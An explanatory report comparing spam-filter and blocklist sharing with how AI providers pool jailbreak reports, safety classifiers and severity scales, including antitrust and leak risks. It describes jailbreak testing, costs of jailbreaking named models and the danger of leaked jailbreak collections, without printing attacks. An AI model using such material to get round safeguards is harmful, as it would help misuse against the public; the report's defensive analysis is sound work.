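*F* is the cumulative chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom for each word. It turns each sum into a number between 0 and 1 that is high if the words point strongly in one direction. By default, SpamBayes treats a message as legitimate if its score is at most 0.15, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between, according to Nelson, Barreno and colleagues in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*.

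For the programmer, "Order free Lisp book" gets an *S* of about 0.80 and an *H* of about 0.89. The final score is 0.45, so SpamBayes marks the message as unsure, which seems reasonable for an advertisement about the programmer's favourite subject. The colleague's copy scores 0.95 and is still marked as spam. According to the developers, people usually agree that messages marked as unsure are hard to classify.

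### One person's mail or everyone's

Graham wanted every user to have a personal filter that would apply that user's own definition of spam and recognise the words typical of their legitimate mail. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) reports that his own filter missed four of about 1,750 spam messages in a month, a catch rate of 99.75%. It had blocked five of about 7,740 legitimate messages (0.06%), though he thought this sample too small to trust. He also expected personal filters to slow spammers down, since a message that got past one filter might not get past the next.

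These results come from one man who sorted thousands of messages and wrote the filter himself. His filter let through spam offering contract programming because it had been trained on his real mail, which used the same words. He suggested that the only answer might be a central list of the domains that spam advertises. Although he was the best-known advocate of personal filters, he had already called in his first essay for a giant shared collection of spam that everyone's filters could use.

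Most people label far too little mail to train their own filter. Weinberger, Dasgupta and colleagues (2009) write in *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning* that "Webmail users are notoriously lazy in labeling emails", and those who label nothing still expect the filter to work. Their data, probably from Yahoo's mail service, contained 3.2 million labelled messages from 433,167 users, or about seven per user. A shared filter can learn from all 3.2 million, so it works from a new user's first day and can block types of spam that the user has never seen but others have reported.

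A shared filter doesn't always adapt quickly, though. Zheleva and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on a huge amount of mail may need many new examples before its decisions change, and a spam campaign may be over by then. Fingerprint-based filters can react after a handful of reports, so it makes sense to use them alongside a classifier.

The main drawback of a common filter is that it must give each message the same score for every user. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) uses the term "gray mail" for messages that some users want and others consider spam, and argues that even the best possible common filter will handle them badly. Adding a simple model of each user's preferences to a common filter increased the amount of spam it caught by up to 40%.

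Weinberger and colleagues combined a common filter and a personal one in a single model. It enters each word of a message twice, once by itself and once with the user's ID attached. Everyone's labels adjust the weight of the plain word, but only that user's labels adjust the weight of the word with the ID. The model adds up both sets of weights. Someone who has never labelled anything has no personal weights, so they get the common filter.

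A separate weight for each word and each user would require about 16 trillion weights, since there were 40 million different words and more than 400,000 users. The researchers used a hash function to assign all of them to a table of about four million places. Many weights shared a place, but this did little damage. The researchers trained the model on ten days of mail and tested it on the next four, setting the threshold to block exactly 1% of legitimate messages. On average, up to 30% less spam got through than with the common filter alone.

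The researchers' threshold was not very demanding. Graham had considered a filter that caught 92% of spam with a 1.16% false positive rate unacceptable for many people, and the 30% figure may not hold at stricter settings. But a small test supports the same conclusion. *Robust Online Multi-Task Learning with Correlative and Personalized Structures* (2017) compared common, personal and combined filters on 7,068 messages from four users. The combined filter did best, although these users had far more labelled mail than the typical Yahoo user.

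Letting people correct their own spam filter is fairly safe, because a bad correction mostly affects their own inbox. An AI provider, however, cannot let someone who asks for help with a weapon overrule its classifier. If several AI providers shared a classifier, each provider would take the role of the individual mail user. A company that offers a story-writing tool, for example, could add its own corrections for violent scenes without changing the shared model for everyone else.

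Gmail also combines shared models with personal ones. *Spam does not bring us joy* (Kumaran, 2019), a post by a Gmail product manager, explains that machine learning finds patterns across all mail and also helps adapt the filter to each user. Kumaran's later, undated post, *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, adds that the filters learn when users mark a message as spam or indicate that they want a sender's mail in their inbox. Neither post explains how heavily the filters weigh one user's corrections against everyone else's.

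Both posts state that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but neither gives a false positive rate. The 2019 post also reports that new models were blocking about 100 million more spam messages a day, and describes this spam as part of the remaining 0.1%. If all 100 million came from that remainder, Gmail must have received at least 100 billion spam messages a day, or about 67 for each of its 1.5 billion monthly users. Kumaran gives no total to check this against.

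## What do AI providers share now, and what limits it?

AI companies share much less than mail operators do. The largest exchange reports of jailbreaks and attackers, and anyone can download some safety classifiers or query others online. But none of these arrangements lets one classifier decide what to block for several frontier providers (the companies with the most capable models). Anthropic and OpenAI each screen requests with their own classifiers.

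### Reports of attacks

Frontier providers share attack reports through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes. It covers:

- weaknesses in models and safeguards, such as jailbreaks and ways to poison training data
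- threats, such as who may be attacking a model and by what route
- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act on its own

A company can list jailbreaks and attackers much as Spamhaus lists abusive addresses. A report about a dangerous capability is more of an advance warning to other companies of what their classifiers may soon have to block.

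Members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged whole collections of jailbreaks by February 2026, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the six companies that took part. Each company decides for itself what to do with a report, but their agreement allows only nine kinds of use, all for safety or security. A member may, for instance, test its own models with a shared jailbreak, strengthen its defences against it, or use it to generate synthetic training examples.

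Because of that last permission, a collection of jailbreaks can serve as both shared data and a list of indicators. A classifier trained on variations of a jailbreak may catch a version that nobody has reported.

The Forum writes that the first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it gives no figures. Useful figures would include how many of the jailbreaks worked on more than one company's models and how quickly the other companies fixed them.

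One outside test suggests that access to the reports doesn't make safeguards equally strong. FAR.AI, a research organisation, measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Grok's developer was not among the Forum's six members, but Google had been part of the agreement for 16 months. The test does not show that sharing was useless, because Google's safeguards might have been even weaker without the agreement.

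In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, extended their cooperation to countering distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, explains that they planned to use the Forum to detect and publicly report attempts by Chinese companies to copy their models this way. Each request in such an attempt may look harmless, and the evidence may lie in who sends the requests and how many they send. Detecting these attempts is therefore more like judging a mail server by its history than reading one message.

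A much larger group has proposed a separate exchange. In August 2026, more than 120 organisations in an alliance led by Nvidia published plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, according to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026). Members would confidentially report security incidents and near misses and study them together. Under the draft, no single vendor could control the findings, and each organisation would decide whether to apply the resulting advice. The exchange might also publish tests and detection rules.

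Muncaster quotes a security specialist, Jacob Krell, who supports the plan because failures of AI agents often leave "no signature to match and no fix to deploy". If he is right, this exchange could not work like a blocklist. It would mostly produce lessons that each organisation would have to turn into its own safeguards.

### Shared examples

Public collections of labelled text mostly cover ordinary online moderation problems. In 2025, OpenAI still tested a new classifier on examples that Markov and colleagues released in 2022. The Forum has used its members' reports to develop test sets of dual-use prompts about biology and cybersecurity, and guidance on how models should answer them. A company can use such a test set to see which prompts its classifier flags.

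Anthropic's nuclear classifier began with a list of signs that separate questions about building a weapon from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Such a list is simpler than a set of examples. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after nuclear weapons, gave Anthropic the list after spending a year trying to get dangerous answers from Claude. The list's security classification was low enough for Anthropic's staff to use it.

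Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated hundreds of synthetic prompts to test it. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the intended labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

These figures also reveal the make-up of the test. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so 5.2% of the harmful prompts must equal 3.8% of all prompts:

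share of harmful prompts = 3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 73%

If the test contained a little over 300 prompts, as FedScoop reported, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless prompts would have a 5% chance of flagging none of those 80. A sample of 80 invented prompts is too small to support Anthropic's conclusion that the classifier "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions".

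Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Forum. It called the project a blueprint that other developers could follow in partnership with the NNSA, but did not offer them the finished classifier in its announcement. Companies that follow the blueprint would each have their own classifier and threshold. But they might all start from the same government list, in which case all their classifiers could miss anything that isn't on it.

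### Shared classifiers

OpenAI shares its gpt-oss-safeguard model under a licence that lets anyone use it, change it and build it into a product. Each developer supplies the policy that the model applies. OpenAI prepared the release with ROOST, which promotes open-source safety tools and now runs a community where users compare their results.

ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes gpt-oss-safeguard as a moderation model "currently used" in some of the products where safety matters most. OpenAI more carefully describes it as an open version of the approach behind Safety Reasoner, an internal tool. Safety Reasoner did slightly better than the open model on ToxicChat, a public test built from messages to a chatbot. Other companies therefore get a model closely related to the classifier OpenAI relies on, and can study that model's reasoning,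 but they don't get OpenAI's classifier itself.

They may also be unable to use it the way OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner. A model that reasons about every message needs a lot of computing power, so OpenAI first runs smaller classifiers to pick out the content worth checking. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up as much as 16% of total computation in some recent launches. The early testers OpenAI names are the chat service Discord and two smaller technology companies, SafetyKit and Tomoro, none of which develops frontier models.

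ROOST promises that gpt-oss-safeguard "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". The volunteers who later had to pay MAPS for its list had no such promise. But permanence also means that OpenAI cannot recall a faulty version. Spamhaus can correct an entry for everyone within minutes, while every company that runs gpt-oss-safeguard has to install a correction itself.

Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are also open-weight classifiers, meaning that their parameters are public, and each comes with its developer's own categories of harm. Developers learn little from a download about how a company uses the model, so it is hard to know how many services depend on any of them. Li and colleagues could estimate how many servers used Spamhaus only because rejected mail often came back with the list's name. Chatbot refusals rarely include the name of the classifier responsible.

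Shared services such as OpenAI's Moderation endpoint also exist, but mainly for companies that build products on other companies' models. Microsoft and Amazon sell filters that their cloud customers can apply to models from several developers. Of these arrangements, the cloud filters are the closest to a filter that everyone uses, although each customer still chooses the service and can adjust at least some of its settings.

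For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses models like those behind the Moderation endpoint only as a first step. They are meant to flag nearly everything that might be relevant, and Safety Reasoner then examines the flagged content more closely. An outside developer who blocks everything such a model flags could refuse many requests that OpenAI would allow.

### Agreeing on how serious a jailbreak is

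A company that receives hundreds of jailbreak reports has to know which to deal with first. Software companies have a similar problem with security flaws, and many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a severity score. In mid-2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies helping to write it. The scale has four axes:

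| Axis | What it measures | What gets a low or high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | High if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | Zero if it works on only one software flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack | High if the model does most of the work |
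| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, the maximum if it is public |

The sum of the four scores determines a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is always level 0. Otherwise reviewers can raise the level, for instance if the company has no quick fix, but they cannot lower it.

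Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would have been serious. The same jailbreak would be level 0 today, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

A classifier is also harder for companies to share because a request that is dangerous when sent to the strongest model may be harmless when sent to a weaker one. Anthropic, for example, wants Fable 5 to refuse to look for software flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but it is much less worried about flaws that they can. By contrast, a phishing email does the same damage whichever server delivers it. A shared classifier that sees only the request would be too strict for some models or too lenient for others, unless each company could set its own policy or threshold.

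The Forum proposed its own scale in November 2026. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the scale rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. A common scale would let companies compare reports and still decide for themselves how to respond, much as mail operators can respond differently to different Spamhaus codes.

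Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want a standards body. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that it would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, and that its enforcement powers are still unclear. These tasks do not include running a classifier, but a testing standard could push companies towards similar safeguards, particularly if every model had to pass the same test.

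Some smaller companies are suspicious. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere accusing the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to those developers deciding who writes them. Lawrence Lessig had made a similar objection to blocklists. It would apply more strongly to a shared classifier than to a shared list of jailbreaks, because the classifier contains someone's definition of harm.

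### Antitrust law and the law on cyber threats

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain competition, and exchanging information can be part of such an agreement. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies were unlikely to break this law by sharing cybersecurity information. According to FDD, they made an exception for information that could reveal important business details or affect prices. A description of a jailbreak would seldom do either. Evidence of distillation is riskier because it may include large amounts of data about customers and how they use a model. FDD argues that the exception has made AI companies cautious.

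A bigger antitrust dispute, which broke out in September 2026, is about slowing AI development rather than sharing. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them agree to slow development. The administration's phrase implies that the companies want to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also questioned their sincerity. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covers a suit alleging that the four companies had already coordinated a slowdown that harmed paying subscribers.

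Sharing a report about a jailbreak doesn't limit what customers can buy, as an agreement to slow down would. The competition lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that frontier companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse but proposes a way to structure safety talks. In November 2026, commentators in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether existing law is clear enough.

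Some kinds of sharing fall between these two cases. One example would be a joint list of banned users whom all the companies agreed to refuse. David Post described the RBL approvingly as a group boycott, but a group boycott by competitors can violate antitrust law. A common threshold for refusing requests could also look like an agreement about what to sell. Both would probably be easier to defend if the companies shared only evidence and each made its own decision.

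The United States also has a law for sharing information about cyberattacks, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies that share this information from some lawsuits and gives them an antitrust exemption when they exchange it with one another. By late November 2026 the law had lapsed twice and was due to expire again on 11 December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want its protections to last through 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, will not accept a long renewal without a provision about speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*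 (2026).

Even a permanent version of the law might not cover much of what AI companies want to share, because Congress wrote it for attacks on computer systems. It clearly covers stolen passwords, but it may not cover a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a pathogen, since nobody has broken into a system. FDD wants Congress to name cooperation between AI companies in the law. It also wants the government to speed up a planned centre where AI companies could share threats with one another and with federal agencies. The administration proposed the centre in July 2025, but in February 2026 a senior official said there was no timeline for it.

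Companies may worry about regulators as well as lawsuits. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing a report with each other also obliges them to report an incident to the government. This warning serves the Forum's members, who would rather avoid broad reporting duties, but it is still plausible, especially for near misses, which a company could otherwise keep to itself.

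### Private conversations, trade secrets and leaks

The best evidence about misuse is in users' conversations, which may also contain names, medical details or an employer's secrets. In the European Union, a company needs a legal basis to pass personal data to another company. Mail operators reduced a similar problem by sharing fingerprints of messages, but fingerprints are little help with requests that people write in their own words.

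Anthropic and the NNSA used synthetic prompts, so Anthropic did not have to hand over its users' conversations or the NNSA reveal classified information. But the prompts were tidier than real conversations, and false positives on discussions of Middle East news appeared only in real traffic. A later step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. Anthropic could find and correct the problem because it could see its own traffic, but a partner that received only the synthetic prompts would have had no warning of it.

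Trade secrets also limit sharing. To explain why a jailbreak worked, a company may have to describe how its safeguards fit together or what an unreleased model can do. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property, and its limits on use should stop a member from using a rival's report to improve a product in other ways. But a company may find it hard to tell whether a rival has broken those limits, so it has a reason to leave out details, including ones that would help others fix the same weakness.

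The most serious risk is that a list of working jailbreaks leaks. Anyone who obtains it can use the jailbreaks immediately, whereas a spammer who sees a blocklist mainly learns which addresses to stop using. Anthropic's draft scale gives a confidential jailbreak the lowest score for discoverability and a public one the highest, so one leak could make every unfixed jailbreak on the list more severe.

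The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. Suppose each has a 2% chance of leaking the collection in a given year, independently of the others. With six recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. With 120, it is about 91%. The 2% is invented, but the calculation helps explain why the Forum started with a handful of companies. A group as large as the one behind the Shared AI Findings Exchange would do better to circulate lessons and detection rules than working attacks.

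This leaves out many of the companies that might benefit most. A small mail operator can use the same Spamhaus lists as a large one, but a small AI company gets no jailbreak reports from the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. It also wants to distribute tools that are too sensitive to publish. A classifier trained on the jailbreaks could be one such tool, since companies could use it without seeing the attacks. They would still have to keep it secure, because an attacker with a copy could test new jailbreaks on it in private.

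## How much does pooling signals improve detection?

Sharing reports takes work and creates risks, so it matters how often one provider's reports describe abuse that another would have missed. The Frontier Model Forum does not give this figure for its members. The closest test comes from Google, which runs several services that people abuse in different ways.

### A test with six Google services

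In *The Abuse Sharing Economy*, Thomas, Amira and colleagues (2016) built an experimental exchange from six Google services' records of 45 million abusive IP addresses over two weeks in April 2015. Each service dealt with a different problem: spam sent to Gmail, spam comments, fake likes and subscriptions on YouTube, fake accounts, websites that spread malware, and failed CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop automated programs).

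A spam email has little in common with a fake account, so the researchers reduced every report to four facts that all six services could supply: the address, the date, the amount of traffic from that address, and the share of that traffic the service considered abusive. They then calculated how much of one service's abuse came from addresses that another service had reported on the same day.

An average service could have blocked 14% of its abusive traffic this way, but the results varied widely:

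| Abuse to be caught | Addresses reported for | Share caught | Share caught using only addresses with over 90% abusive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | Failed CAPTCHAs | 43% | 10% |
| Fake accounts | Spam comments | 15% | 0–1% |
| Fake accounts | Fake YouTube activity | 13% | 0–1% |
| Abuse of the other five services | Spam sent to Gmail | 4–13% | 2–10% |

The 43% is less impressive than it looks. People often have to solve a CAPTCHA to open an account, so the two services may have been reporting the same attempt.

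The 14% average is probably optimistic too. It counts only abuse that the receiving service had already detected on its own, so it doesn't measure how much missed abuse the exchange would have caught. The records give only the day of each report, so some reports may have come too late to help. On the other hand, six companies that run the same kind of service would probably have more attackers in common than Gmail and YouTube do.

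Of the reported addresses, 62% also sent legitimate traffic, so blocking all of them would have been a bad idea. Blocklists based on other services' reports would have stopped 6–16% of the legitimate users opening new accounts. These figures are upper bounds, because some of those users may have been attackers Google had not caught.

Many IP addresses carried both abusive and legitimate traffic because homes, offices and mobile networks often put several devices behind one address. In a single day, 67% of the addresses in Google's logs served at least two devices and 21% served at least five. Focusing on the most abusive addresses would not have solved this, because the top 1%, which sent 48–82% of each service's abuse, were even less likely than other abusive addresses to send only abuse.

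Addresses also change hands quickly. A device that used Google every day went through 20 addresses in two weeks on average, and 66% of abusive addresses were abusive on only one day. A provider that acts on last week's report may therefore block someone who had nothing to do with the abuse. Reassignment doesn't fully explain why the abuse was so brief, because even among addresses that had kept at least one user for a week or more, most were abusive on only one day, except those used for email spam or malware hosting. Attackers may have been switching addresses to avoid detection.

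Finally, most attackers specialised. Criminals who rent infected computers could use each one for every profitable kind of abuse, but only 6% of abusive addresses attacked two or more services on the same day. The kinds of abuse also varied by region. For example, the United States hosted 41% of the addresses that spread malware, while India had the largest share of those that created fake accounts.

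Thomas and colleagues concluded that a service should use pooled reports as one input to its own classifier, and that new services with weak defences would benefit most.

### Adding up blocklists

Spam blocklists all look for the same kind of abuse, so their entries should overlap more. Sinha, Bailey and Jahanian (2008), in *Shades of Grey*, compared four of them on about a million messages that arrived at a large academic network over ten days. The researchers used SpamAssassin to decide which messages were spam. The last three rows below are calculated from the overlaps they reported:

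| Block a message if its sender is on | Spam caught | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| NJABL | 2% | 0.2% |
| SORBS | 35% | 9.5% |
| SpamCop | 65% | 2.3% |
| Spamhaus | 64% | 0.6% |
| Spamhaus or SpamCop | 72% | 2.9% |
| Spamhaus, SpamCop or SORBS | 79% | 11.4% |
| At least two of those three | 64% | 1.0% |

An operator who used all three of the larger lists would have caught 14 percentage points more spam than with the best single list, but would have blocked about one legitimate message in nine. The lists mostly caught the same spam but blocked different legitimate messages, so combining them nearly summed their false positive rates and improved detection much less. Together they missed 21% of spam, compared with the 8% or so (0.36 × 0.35 × 0.65) they would have missed if their misses had been independent.

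Requiring two lists to agree would have caught no more spam than using Spamhaus alone, and would have blocked slightly more legitimate mail. A provider that already has one very good source may gain little from a vote that includes worse ones.

These error rates are approximate. SpamAssassin can itself consult blocklists, so it wasn't a fully independent benchmark. Raising its threshold from 5.0 to 5.5 increased the measured false positive rate of Spamhaus from 0.6% to 4.0%.

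Most of the spam that every list missed came from small senders. Of the 67,442 outside addresses that no list caught, most were active on the network for only a second, and just 100 sent it 20 or more spam messages.

### How quickly lists catch new senders

Ramachandran and Feamster (2006) expected that a blocklist could not stop senders that appear once and vanish. Their paper, *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers*, examined more than 10 million spam messages sent to a domain with no real users and compared the senders with a record of 117,268 machines infected with Bobax, a worm that turns computers into spam relays. The domain had received spam from 4,693 of those machines, about 65% of which had sent it spam only once.

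But about 80% of the spam that Bobax machines sent to the domain came from addresses already on at least two of eight blocklists, compared with just over half of all the spam. A machine that sent spam to this domain once had probably sent it to many others, and somebody had reported it. This is the clearest evidence from email that pooling signals can catch what one organisation could not catch alone.

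A year later, results were less encouraging. *Filtering Spam with Behavioral Blacklisting* (Ramachandran, Feamster and Vempala, 2007) checked spam at two trap domains against Spamhaus and SpamCop as it arrived. At the first domain, 35% of the spam came from addresses on neither list, and at the second, 10%. After a month, the addresses that had sent 20% of the spam at the first domain and 8.5% at the second were still on neither list. How well a shared list works evidently depends a good deal on which spam an organisation receives.

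The same researchers examined 33 million spam messages sent to 115 domains in March 2007. On any given day, about 10% of the spamming addresses had never sent mail to any of those domains before, so the domains could not have recognised these addresses even by sharing every report instantly.

Delay also matters because spammers can profit very quickly. Chachra (2014) estimated that domains advertised in spam earned 87% of their revenue, or about $147 each, after they appeared on a blocklist. Filters had only moved the messages to spam folders, where willing customers found them. If blocklisting had cut off access to the site, each domain would still have earned about $21, more than the $0.10 to $10 it cost to replace.

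Pooling can also help detect spammers nobody has reported yet. Ramachandran and colleagues built a filter that groups senders by the set of domains they write to, a pattern no single domain could see in its own mail. A new address gets a high score if it writes to the same domains as a group of known spammers. They tested the filter on 620 messages that a mail company had accepted from senders who later appeared on a blocklist, and only 65, about 10%, got a high score. The researchers could not measure false positives reliably because nobody knew which of the other accepted messages were legitimate.

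### How little threat feeds overlap

Security companies and volunteers also publish threat intelligence, including feeds that list addresses and files linked to attacks. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019), a different team from the one that measured Spamhaus's reach, compared 47 address feeds over almost eight months. In the categories for spam, malware, infected machines and attempts to exploit software flaws, more than 97% of addresses appeared in only one feed. Feeds of scanners, machines that search the internet for weak points, overlapped more, but 73% of their addresses appeared in only one feed.

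The feeds also missed most scanning addresses. A research network of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses recorded about 20.7 million scanning addresses in three months. The nine scanner feeds combined listed less than 2% of them, and only about 10% of those that had contacted at least 10,000 of the network's addresses in a day. For most of the feeds, the median delay between the network first recording a scanner and the feed listing it was one to three days, and for one feed it was almost nine.

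Some feeds were compiled carelessly. Thirty-three of the 47 included at least one address that could not be reached on the public internet when it was listed, though some of these listings may have been deliberate. Twenty-one included addresses of popular websites, and a customer who blocked everything on two of these feeds would have lost access to GitHub and Dropbox. Larger feeds were not consistently faster or more accurate than smaller ones.

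Paying for better data doesn't necessarily help. *A different cup of TI?* compared two leading commercial threat intelligence vendors on 22 groups of attackers that both claimed to track. On average, the vendors' indicators for the same group overlapped by only 2.5–4.0%, and the shared ones reached the second vendor about a month after the first.

Low overlap can mean that each feed covers a tiny part of one large problem, or that feeds collect data from different places. Either way, another feed adds many new entries, but a buyer can't assume that many of them will ever matter to its own network. Pitsillidis, Kanich and colleagues (2012) had similarly found in *Taster's choice* that different feeds of spam domains suited different purposes, as Li, Dunn and colleagues point out.

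### When pooling helps

A simple model helps to explain these results. Suppose a campaign is about to reach a provider that belongs to a group of *n* providers, and each member has a probability *p* of having already seen it. If the sightings are independent, the chance that no member has seen it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. So:

chance that at least one member has seen it = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.1, a provider alone would recognise 10% of campaigns, and a group of six would recognise 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. A seventh member would add about 5 percentage points, and each further member would add less than the one before.

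When *p* is small, the result is close to *np*, so six providers together recognise nearly six times as many campaigns as one. When *p* is 0.9, each provider already recognises 90% of campaigns, so pooling can add at most 10 percentage points.

The Bobax data give a rough real-world value for *p*. About 4% of the infected machines (4,693 of 117,268) contacted one domain. At that rate, six domains together would detect 22% of the machines, 17 would detect half, and 57 would detect 90%. This may be why blocklists that collect reports from many places can work so well. If sightings are independent, the share of one vendor's list that is also on the other's list is an estimate of the other vendor's *p*. The overlap between the two commercial vendors therefore also suggests a *p* of a few per cent.

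Sightings are seldom independent, however, and reports take time to arrive. Some attacks also happen only once, so nobody can have seen them before. Here is the example with *p* = 0.1 again, with invented values for each problem:

| Assumption | One provider alone | Group of six |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sightings, instant reports | 10% | 47% |
| The six form three pairs, and both members of a pair see the same campaigns | 10% | 27% |
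| Half of all sightings become usable reports too late | 5% | 26% |
| Half of all attacks are one-offs | 5% | 23% |
| All three problems at once | 2.5% | 7% |

Delay and one-off attacks reduce detection by about the same proportion for a lone provider as for the group, so pooling still multiplies detection about fivefold in those rows. Overlapping views reduce the benefit of pooling, because six providers who see the same things in pairs detect only as much as three who see different things.

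False reports accumulate in the same way as true ones. If each of the six providers wrongly reports 0.5% of legitimate senders, independently of the others, blocking on any single report would stop 3% of legitimate senders. Requiring two reports would reduce this to 0.04%, but the group would then recognise only 11% of campaigns in the original example, barely more than one provider recognises alone. A group whose members each see little of the problem would therefore miss most campaigns if it waited for agreement. It makes more sense for each provider to treat a single report as a reason for suspicion and look for other evidence.

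### What could recur across AI providers

For AI companies, pooling would work best with signals that attackers have to reuse. Someone who wants accounts with several providers needs an email address for each, perhaps a phone number, a way to pay, and a machine or proxy to connect from. A payment card is generally harder to replace than an IP address, so a report about a card should stay useful for longer. But if the card is stolen, the provider could block its real owner.

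AI providers that shared IP addresses would face all the problems that Thomas and colleagues found, and a company's entire staff may reach an AI model through one address. IP addresses might be more useful at sign-up. Of the addresses that created fake Google accounts, 69% created no legitimate ones on the same day, a much cleaner signal than most of Google's other services had. AI providers that exchanged reports about fake sign-ups would also be comparing the same kind of abuse, whereas Google's services dealt with different kinds.

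A jailbreak recurs if people copy it and it works on more than one model. One that is widely shared online has a high *p*, so most providers probably know about it already and gain little from another report. A jailbreak known only to a small group or to one company's testers is more valuable to share. Requests in a user's own words seldom recur, so pooled reports would rarely catch them.

Some misuse might be visible only if several providers combine what they see. A person could divide a harmful project into innocent-looking parts and give each part to a different company's model. Spotting this would require something like the filter that grouped senders by the domains they wrote to. But that filter needed records of how everyone behaved, including people nobody had reported. AI providers would find it much harder to justify sharing such records than a list of banned accounts.

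It is hard to establish how often the same people misuse several providers' models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to work together against distillation, so they presumably think they have some adversaries in common. FAR.AI expects that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others. This is plausible, but FAR.AI tested models' safeguards, not attackers' behaviour. A provider normally sees only what happens on its own models, unless the user mentions another. Members of the Frontier Model Forum could measure the overlap, and get the nearest equivalent of Google's 14%, by counting how many accounts or jailbreaks reported by one member later turned up at another.

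Even a modest overlap could help a provider decide which classifier flags to examine first. In the earlier example, 100 of 10 million requests are harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest. Suppose other providers have reported the accounts behind 14 of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, the latter either by mistake or because someone else now uses the account.

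Blocking all the reported accounts would stop those 14 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. If the provider used the reports only to rank its classifier's flags, the flags on reported accounts would cover about 13 harmful requests and 400 harmless ones. One in 31 of these flags would be right, compared with one in 420 overall, and a small team could review all the flags on reported accounts. The 14% comes from Google's services, the 1% is invented, and the calculation assumes that the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the reports.

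Weaker providers might gain even more from other companies' defences than from their reports. In FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison, the four models ranked as follows, from least to most secure. A "universal" jailbreak is one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field:

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all the fields tested, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
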